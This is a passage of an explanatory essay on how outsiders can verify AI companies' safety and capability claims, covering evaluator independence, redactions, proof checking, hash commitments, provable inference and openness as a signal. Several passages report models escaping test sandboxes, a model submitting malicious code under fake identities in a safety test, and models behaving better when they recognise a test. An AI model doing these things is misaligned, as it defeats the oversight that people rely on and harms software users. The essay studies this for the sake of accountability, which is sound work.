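The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions, because anything that helps competitors copy a safety method may also help them build stronger models. This conflict is more serious for some kinds of evidence than for others. A competitor would learn little about training from details of how a company monitors its agents, though those details might help an attacker. Estimates of algorithmic progress could help a competitor considerably. Cotra's case is therefore strongest for the evidence in METR's October review and weakest for the evidence in its acceleration assessment, where Anthropic redacted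 the most.

The third benefit, wider scrutiny, is the most important for lay readers. Few of them would read the underlying evidence, but they would gain from critics who did. Publication can attract hostile and unexpected reviewers, who may ask questions that six people admitted by the company would not think of. Evaluators also have more reason to be careful when strangers can find their mistakes.

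Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible, but she cites METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face as an example of getting close. METR explained its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Nobody could say the same of METR's acceleration assessment, which Cotra knew only from the public version.

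Insisting on publication could also reduce access, because a company that expects its secrets to be published will show an evaluator less, and no law yet requires it to show anything. METR's two kinds of report reflect this trade-off. The practical compromise is to publish by default and make the company justify each exception to the evaluator, who can then tell readers whether the justification was sound.

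### Is METR independent enough?

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) gives the most hostile answer, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. He wrote in September, before Anthropic published its detailed terms, but most of his objections still apply.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would exclude people with such connections. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed another conflict in its acceleration assessment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These disclosures let readers take the conflicts into account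 but do not remove them.

The financial objection is less straightforward. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but admits he can't prove it. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR probably doesn't need any one company's free credits. Influence from funders who would profit from Anthropic's success is subtler and harder to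 rule out.

METR has about 35 staff, against thousands at Anthropic, and its small size matters more for some jobs than others. The acceleration assessment showed that two and a half people can answer one well-chosen question. But six people can't watch everything a company of Anthropic's size does, so a lack of warnings from them doesn't show that nothing is wrong.

Gyges's strongest point is that a company can remove the outsiders it selects. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can end the arrangement. METR has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in that position may unconsciously soften what it writes.

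*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Those ties might make an evaluator too alarmed, while friendships with company staff might make it too lenient. The two biases wouldn't reliably cancel out, because an evaluator could be too quick to believe both that AI is powerful and that Anthropic is handling it well.

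A reader can still learn something from an evaluator who may be biased. Suppose a company's claim has a 50% chance of being sound, and an unbiased evaluator would endorse 90% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones. An endorsement from that evaluator would raise the reader's estimate to 90%. If there were a 30% chance that the evaluator would endorse anything the company wrote, an endorsement would raise the estimate only to about 72%. Criticism would lower the estimate to 10% in either case, because an evaluator who endorses everything would not have criticised the claim.

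METR's criticisms of Anthropic therefore deserve more weight than its agreement in judging whether it is lenient. Those criticisms have been substantial. In March, before METR had any embedded team, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In May it judged that the company's argument about automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and in November it reported that the July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. METR doesn't approve everything, but we can't tell from these cases what it would do if a finding threatened its whole relationship with Anthropic.

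### When legislators ask to see the rest

Liam Byrne's House of Commons committee requested the unredacted acceleration assessment on 27 November 2026. After Anthropic refused, Byrne asked for a confidential copy instead.

The second request is harder to refuse than the first, because other developers wouldn't see a confidential copy unless someone leaked it. Anthropic could fairly reply that politicians' offices are less secure than its own, but it could address that by letting members and their advisers read the document under supervision. If it refuses that as well, its stated reason will explain less of its refusals.

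METR can't give the committee its own copy, because Anthropic's redaction rights bind METR too. A committee in London also has little practical power over a company based in San Francisco, though the US Congress has more. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Legislators with a subpoena wouldn't depend on an invitation, but the experts who know the material best would still be at METR and Anthropic.

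### Judging the evaluator

When a company opens its files to selected outsiders, a lay reader has to take the outsiders' word for what is in them instead of the company's. Anderson's criteria of expertise, honesty and responsibility then apply to the outsiders as well.

METR does well on expertise, because measuring what AI systems can do is its main work and here it also had evidence no other outsider had seen. Its record on honesty is good too. It published the job offer, the disagreement within its team, the check that Anthropic dropped, and reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. An organisation trying to make its result look firm would have left most of these out.

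METR's responsibility to other experts is harder to judge. It has a good reason for not sharing the data, since it couldn't have seen them without accepting the redactions. But its estimate of a doubled pace has had less scrutiny than an ordinary scientific result of similar importance would get.

More evaluators would help if they examined the same questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, has reviewed Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons. It reports that it received 110 pages of additional material and answers to more than 70 questions, and that it agreed with the company's assessment. METR has concentrated on sabotage and automated research, so the two groups can't confirm each other's findings. Anthropic says it eventually wants several teams with third-tier access, each publishing its own analysis of the company's overall risk and important decisions. If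 those teams had different funders and social circles and reached the same conclusions, a lay reader would have something closer to the consensus that Anderson recommends looking for.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models, although it says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a government paid the evaluators and gave them a legal right to stay, they could criticise a redaction without risking their access.

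## Can a claim be checked while its data or methods stay secret?

Competent outsiders can check some claims about AI, but not others, without seeing the model, the training data or the method behind them. When any competent outsider can check a claim, lay readers don't have to rely on one chosen evaluator.

| Claim | How an outsider can check it | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Run the proof through a proof checker | The model that found it |
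| A company wrote down a finding by a certain date | Compare the document with a fingerprint from that date | The finding, until publication is safe |
| A public model can do a task | Ask it to | The weights and the training method |
| A particular model wrote a reply | Check a cryptographic proof | The weights |
| A training method can work | Try it on an open model | The company's own version |
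| A model has no dangerous tendency | No conclusive check | |
| A company reported all its tests | No conclusive check | |
| A company uses its unreleased models as it says | No conclusive check | |

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds:

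1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody had tailored it to this proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported this, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found no errors in any of its 175,187 modules.
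3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that third parties had written in different programming languages.

Using different checkers matters because Lean can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to interpreting such checks, mentions a recent bug in Lean's checking. Two of the checkers in the Riemann case come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

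None of these checks involves the model, so the Riemann hypothesis would remain proved even if Anthropic never released Claude's weights or training data. Secrecy matters only for other claims, such as how much of the work Claude did, for which readers depend mostly on Alpöge's account.

Few lay readers could run the checks themselves, so they still rely on trust, but they are trusting dozens of people who worked separately, any of whom could have become famous by finding an error. Anderson wanted lay readers to look for this kind of accountability to other experts.

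In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the posted arguments, which is slower but doesn't require access to the model. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, none of which had Lean code.

The code is useful only if it proves the paper's results. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who heard that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

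A formal statement can also be subtly wrong. Xena gives code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But the code allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. An error that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, since the proof would compile but show nothing of interest.

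An expert can spot such a mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the hardest definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because its statement was already in a library that experts trusted.

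### Fingerprints of secret documents

Software flaws usually have to stay secret until somebody fixes them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that Anthropic's new model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of them because maintainers had not yet fixed them. It acknowledged that this made some of its claims difficult to verify, and published hash commitments for some of the flaws and for the programs that exploited them.

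A hash commitment works like this:

1. The company writes a document, such as a report on a flaw.
2. It runs the document through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Anthropic's strings in April were 56 characters long. Changing a single comma in the document would produce a completely different string.
3. The company publishes the string and keeps the document secret. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document that gives the same one.
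4. Once the flaw is fixed, the company publishes the document. Anyone can run it through the same formula and confirm that the string matches.

If a secret document is short and predictable, an outsider could hash likely versions until one matched the published hash. The usual remedy is to add random characters to the document before hashing it.

Anthropic promised to replace each of the April strings with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Because the promise has a time limit, readers can tell that the company has broken it if a string is still unexplained long after its deadline.

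Anthropic now keeps a much longer list, a public dashboard of flaws found by Claude models, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629 that it knew of. Anthropic doesn't say how many hashes it has opened, but the public security records on the page cover 98 separate flaws, about 1.3% of the list. The number opened may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a record. Most of the list therefore still can't be checked, though many entries aren't due for disclosure yet.

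The dates on the list are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. To prove that a document existed by a certain day, an outsider needs a copy of the hash saved on that day.

A dishonest company could also publish hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the forecast that came true. Readers should therefore check how many hashes a company has published without ever revealing the documents behind them. Anthropic's list helps because withdrawn entries stay on the page, labeled, with their hashes.

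Even an opened hash proves only that the company had the document, not that the flaw was real or that an AI found it. Fixes are better evidence that a flaw was real, because maintainers have little reason to repair software that works. Later figures can also be compared with one of Anthropic's April claims, that outside security experts agreed exactly with Claude's rating of a flaw's severity in 89% of 198 cases. By November the figure was 88% of 1,868 cases. Anthropic hired the firms that made these assessments, so the comparison isn't fully independent, but the early sample doesn't seem to have been lucky or flattering.

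Hash commitments could be useful for much more than software flaws. A company could publish a hash of the private version of a risk report, and a legislator who later received a copy could use the hash to check that nobody had changed it. Publishing the hash would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing to competitors. Since a company couldn't cite expense or competition as a reason to refuse, refusing would be more suspicious than declining to publish the report.

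### Trying a public model

When a company says that a public model can do something, outsiders can test the claim by giving the model the task. They don't need the weights or the training data, and a success can be convincing even if nobody knows how the model works.

One of the flaws described in Anthropic's April report was a 17-year-old hole in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker take complete control of some servers. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found the hole and written a working attack with no human help after the first request. Carlini and colleagues mention that an independent security company got an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit the same hole, though only with human guidance. The company didn't need Anthropic's confidential files to try this, because Opus 4.6 was publicly available.

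The test made Anthropic's claim more believable, since a stronger model could plausibly do alone what a weaker one did with help. But it couldn't establish whether Mythos Preview had worked alone, because Anthropic had given that model only to selected partners. The test also covered only exploiting the hole, not finding it among hundreds of files.

Testing through a public interface also can't settle a claim about an earlier version of a model, as Epoch AI's test of o3 showed.

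### Proving which model answered

A customer can't be sure which model is replying. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that a service could secretly substitute a cheaper model or an attacker could tamper with the reply, and that output quality is not a reliable way to tell. Similarly, evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves to customers, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

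A company could let others check a claim about its model by publishing the weights, but a zero-knowledge proof can allow the check while the weights stay secret. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes such proofs as a way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A standard illustration involves a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind man. His friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

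Anthropic and its collaborators built a prototype called FlashProve that does something comparable for language models. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. For each reply, it then produces a proof that the committed weights generated that text. The proof encodes the billions of small calculations behind the reply so that a limited number of random checks would almost certainly reveal a false step. A hash function determines the checks, so the provider can't pick convenient ones and the customer doesn't have to ask questions. The customer's computer verifies the proof without receiving the weights.

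Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec report what this costs for Llama 4 Maverick, a large model whose weights Meta had already made public:

- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.
- Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words.
- The proof for a request of that length takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 to 21 seconds.
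- Producing the proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing time on AI chips as producing the reply.

No company will prove every reply when each proof takes that much computing time, but companies may not have to. If an auditor picked one reply in a thousand to be proved, after the company had sent them all, the proofs would add only about 7% to 10% to the total computing time. A company that secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 random checks. The limit on length is a bigger obstacle, because an AI agent working on a long task can process hundreds of thousands of tokens.

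The software also needs more scrutiny. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but doesn't guarantee that the protocol in the paper, its Lean version and the running code all match. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there shouldn't make a correct checker accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights.

If FlashProve or a successor needed little enough computation, an evaluator and a customer could compare commitments to check whether they had used the same model. With such proofs, readers of the Chatbot Arena ranking could have seen that the Llama 4 version in second place was not the one they could download. They still couldn't have learned from the proofs which version was better. A proof shows which weights produced a reply, but not how the company trained them, whether the reply is true or what the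 model would do with a different prompt.

### Repeating a secret method

Outsiders can sometimes test a claim about a secret method by trying something similar on a model they control. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, and that more of this training kept improving the results. It did not publish the details of the training method or the model's full reasoning.

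In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model similar to o1, and described how it had trained the model. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American high school students, against 79.2% for o1. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning alone raised the score of another DeepSeek model from 15.6% to 71%. Researchers at Berkeley soon reproduced the effect on a small scale by training an open model to solve arithmetic puzzles for about $30.

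These results made it very hard to doubt OpenAI's central claim that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning, but they didn't show that OpenAI had used the same method or that every number in its announcement was right. DeepSeek also kept its training data secret, and OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which would make R1 a less independent test. The Berkeley experiment avoided that problem but was far too small to provide much evidence about the largest models.

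Replication works best for claims that something is possible. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the outside researchers may have missed an undisclosed part of the method or had too little computing power. Google's researchers raised this kind of objection when Kahng's group couldn't match their results on chip design. A company that keeps its method secret can always raise it, so failed replications will rarely refute the company's claims.

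### What outsiders can't check

All these methods confirm that something exists or happened, such as a proof, a document or a reply. They are much less useful for checking a company's claim that something does not exist or did not happen, and many of the most important safety claims are of this kind.

A developer may claim that its model has no tendency to deceive people or break out of its restrictions. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a more modest claim, that in Anthropic's controlled tests the new model was less prone to escape from sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain it. An evaluator with enough access could repeat those tests, but good results would not rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence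 level, which would mean 3,000 failures over a million uses.

Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code to a real software project. Newer Claude models that the institute tested later attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have been safer or better at recognising a test, and repeating the same test could not fully separate these explanations.

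A claim to have reported every test is just as hard to check. A commitment stops a company from later changing what it said, but can't show what it left out. Anthropic's list of hashes covers only flaws that it has reported or plans to report, while its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Many of the others may be false alarms or duplicates. Anthropic published the larger number itself, but readers could not have learned it from the hashes alone.

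Cryptographic proofs don't prevent selective withholding either. The same mathematics that proves which model wrote a reply could in principle prove that a model scored 90% on a public test, but not that the company had tried only one model. Meta could have supplied a valid proof for the best of its 27 private versions of Llama 4 without disclosing the other 26. The proof might even make the withholding more misleading, because the published score would seem beyond question.

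The best way to stop a company from hiding some of its attempts at a test is to have an outside organisation hold the only copy and log every attempt. The organisation can then publish the number of attempts along with the best score. The company could still practise on similar questions of its own, but it couldn't quietly discard an official result.

Unreleased models are the hardest case, because outsiders can't query them and may not know they exist. A developer might say that it doesn't let such a model change its own safety monitoring, or that it uses most of its computing power to serve customers. Razzaq suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to confirm that particular machines were answering requests, which would help to check the second claim and might help to enforce a limit on the pace of AI development. But regulators would also need a complete list of the company's machines,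 since a proof about one data centre doesn't cover another they don't know about.

Checking claims like these requires someone who can search the company's own records and notice what is missing. That could be an embedded evaluator, a government inspector or an employee with a legal right to report what she finds.

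## What does openness tell a reader about a source?

AI companies also publish things they aren't required to. They give away models, describe their methods and sometimes report their own failures, and readers often trust them more for it. Whether that trust is justified depends on what the company would have done if it had something to hide.

### When disclosure is a credible signal

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how a difficult act can reveal a hidden quality. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one. If everybody could get a degree with the same effort, it would tell employers nothing about an applicant's ability.

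Publishing evidence can work in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any source gains 10 from being believed and loses 4 by publishing. A source with sound evidence then has a net gain of 6 from publishing. So does a source with unsound evidence, if nobody notices the fault. If a critic finds it, the source isn't believed and loses 14, which is the 4 from publishing plus 10 in damage to its reputation. On average, the unsound source therefore benefits from publishing as long as its chance of being caught is below 30%. In a field where critics examine one release in ten, both kinds of source will publish, and a reader can't tell them apart by their openness.

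For openness to tell a reader much about a source, outsiders have to be able to verify what the source publishes, and enough of them have to do it. It also matters whether the source chose what to publish after seeing the results. Psychologists can prevent that choice with registered reports, which a journal accepts based on the study's plan before anyone knows the outcome. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for registered reports, which would explain part of the gap. But an ordinary paper can include public data and code and still report only the one attempt that succeeded out of several.

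Unsound work sometimes comes with open data. In 2020, the team behind a well-known 2012 paper on honesty posted its original data, including car mileages that drivers had supposedly reported to an insurer. The next year, the psychology blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the mileages, and the journal retracted the paper. The open data was not a sign of good work, but publishing it was useful because the critics needed it to find the fraud.

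### Open weights, secret data

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can test the model in ways the developer didn't choose. That is how readers learned that the downloadable version of Llama 4 ranked far below the version Meta had entered in Chatbot Arena. A developer that has exaggerated what its model can do therefore has more to lose from releasing the weights than an honest one. But outsiders can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on, or whether the developer has hidden a bad test result or an incident.

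Developers also have commercial reasons to release weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would for a company that sold access. A company that is behind may also give its model away to win users who would otherwise pay a rival. These motives are legitimate, but an evasive company could have them as easily as a candid one.

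"Open-washing" means calling a product open while withholding much of what openness usually involves. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) rated more than 45 models on 14 aspects of openness, from training data to licences. They found that many models described as open source were "open weight" at best. They also noted that the label has legal value, because the EU's AI Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose the most serious risks.

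The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the 1990s, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but doesn't have to release the data. Most models that people call open don't meet this definition, yet critics in the free software movement still thought it too lenient, since nobody can fully study a model without its data. The Initiative replied that some data, such as medical records, can't lawfully be shared.

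| | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) | Olmo 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chinese company | American company | American nonprofit, the Allen Institute for AI |
| Weights | Released | Released | Released |
| Account of the training method | Detailed | Outline | Detailed |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld | Released |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Released |
| Developer's description | "Fully open-source" | "Open-weight" | "Fully open" |

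DeepSeek explained its method in much more detail than OpenAI did, but only OpenAI's label was accurate. As recently as September 2026, Mozilla found that no notable model with downloadable weights met the definition's requirement on data. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release weights, scored below average in the latest Transparency Index.

Before *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek responded to reviewers' comments by adding details about its data and the model's safety that the original release had left out. It also said that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though the model's web data probably included some AI-written text. This may well be true, but outsiders would need the training data to check it.

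Companies can also be open about bad news while keeping their models closed. Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights and says little about how it trains them, but it disclosed that some of its safety filters had been off for eleven months. A reader shouldn't assume that a company that is open about one thing is open about others.

### Admitting faults

*Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* describes a February 2023 survey in which 70% of American adults thought that scientists would not publish a finding that ran counter to the interests of the organisation behind the study. A company's admission of bad news is therefore more surprising than a boast, and usually more believable, because few companies would invent an embarrassing failure.

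Admitting a fault can also benefit a source. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that researchers who criticised their own work seemed more trustworthy and credible to the public. This helps honest researchers, but it also gives a source that is hiding a large fault a reason to admit some small ones, which makes an admission weaker evidence of candour. An admission is better evidence when it is specific, when it puts the source at a disadvantage, and when the source had to make it under a rule that applied before anyone knew the result.

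### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures that AI companies rarely share. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

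Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. For each token in the test text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If a model gave every correct token the same probability, that probability would be 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

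Because OpenAI published numbers for 13 models, others could analyse the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure is easy to misread because earlier progress was so slow. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, about as much as the slower line gives for the whole period up to February 2026. The loss must therefore have barely improved for most of that time, which makes any later progress look dramatic. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but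 thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether it is right. Raschka would have liked to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used for training, which would show how much of the improvement came from training on a larger scale.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that the difference was largely due to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much this matters for reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among such models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35%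 to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models.

Pachocki acknowledged that the disclosure gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the disclosure also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A company that only wanted to advertise might have left out this unflattering period, although it does make the recent improvement look more impressive.

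The disclosure is much weaker on verification. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the text secret, since future models could otherwise train on it, but it could let an outside assessor run the test. Mowshowitz raises concerns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and outsiders can't tell who is right from the published numbers alone.

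OpenAI also picked the measure after seeing the results, and it has an interest in which measure others adopt. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to loss that none of them would cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. A developer that expected to progress mainly by other means would find such limits easy to accept. That is a reason to want other measures alongside OpenAI's numbers, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes don't show the same break in trend. METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but called the idea a hypothesis.

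The disclosure soon prompted another. Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, and on 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" and set out several drawbacks of basing limits on loss. Disclosure theory predicts such a response, because a company's silence looks worse once a rival has published.

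On the same day, Anthropic refused to give the House of Commons committee METR's full assessment. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the redacted parts contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic withheld those figures in early November as commercially sensitive and published at least some of them a month later. Even then, the original reason could still have been sincere and stopped applying within that month, because a secret is worth less once a competitor has revealed its own.

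### A safety threshold in a prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement describing its business and its risks. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy. Investors instead rely on the threat of lawsuits under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets them sue the company over a material falsehood or a misleading omission, usually without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

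The State of AI, a news site, argues that this makes Anthropic's statements to investors different from its earlier warnings about AI, which carried little risk for the company and helped set it apart from other developers. That is right about false reassurance, but the law punishes exaggerated warnings much less. A company is unlikely to lose a lawsuit for listing a danger that never arrives, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. A vague sentence about what "may" happen is therefore weak evidence, even in a prospectus.

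Anthropic's statement on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research was more specific, since the company either had made that determination or hadn't. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the wording developed:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past.
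- On 10 November it also dropped a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The admission about the past is probably the most valuable of these for a lay reader. It describes a concrete failure and weakens Anthropic's claim that it can monitor its own progress, and the company added it to a document that could get it sued. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed the company's safety publications could easily have missed it.

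The statement left out most of what a reader would need to evaluate it. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The material it had redacted from METR's assessment also included forecasts for future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall pace. Anthropic also didn't say what would change. It said it was still evaluating the implications, and its safety policy distinguishes the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

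The same filings also disclosed an operating loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the first amendment added both the new safety text and the company's third-quarter results. The loss is more useful bad news because accounting rules determine how a company calculates it, and the company can't switch to a more favorable measure after a bad quarter. No comparable rule governed how Anthropic measured the acceleration of its research or what it published about it.

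It is also unclear whether meeting the threshold was bad news for investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, meeting the threshold is partly a sign of success. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger of catastrophe. Securities law wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it protects people who buy shares, whose interests are narrower than the public's. AP (2026) had already reported METR's estimate of a doubled pace five days before the statement, so Anthropic revealed less by confirming it than it would have a month earlier.

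### Does openness make people trust research?

In a 2019 telephone survey of 1,253 American adults, reported in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 68% said that the availability of scientists' data and methods matters when deciding whether to believe a finding, compared with 55% for publication in a peer-reviewed journal. But the response rate was 7%, and few people would tell an interviewer that they don't care about openness.

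Experiments, where people judge research with and without signs of openness, give a more mixed picture.

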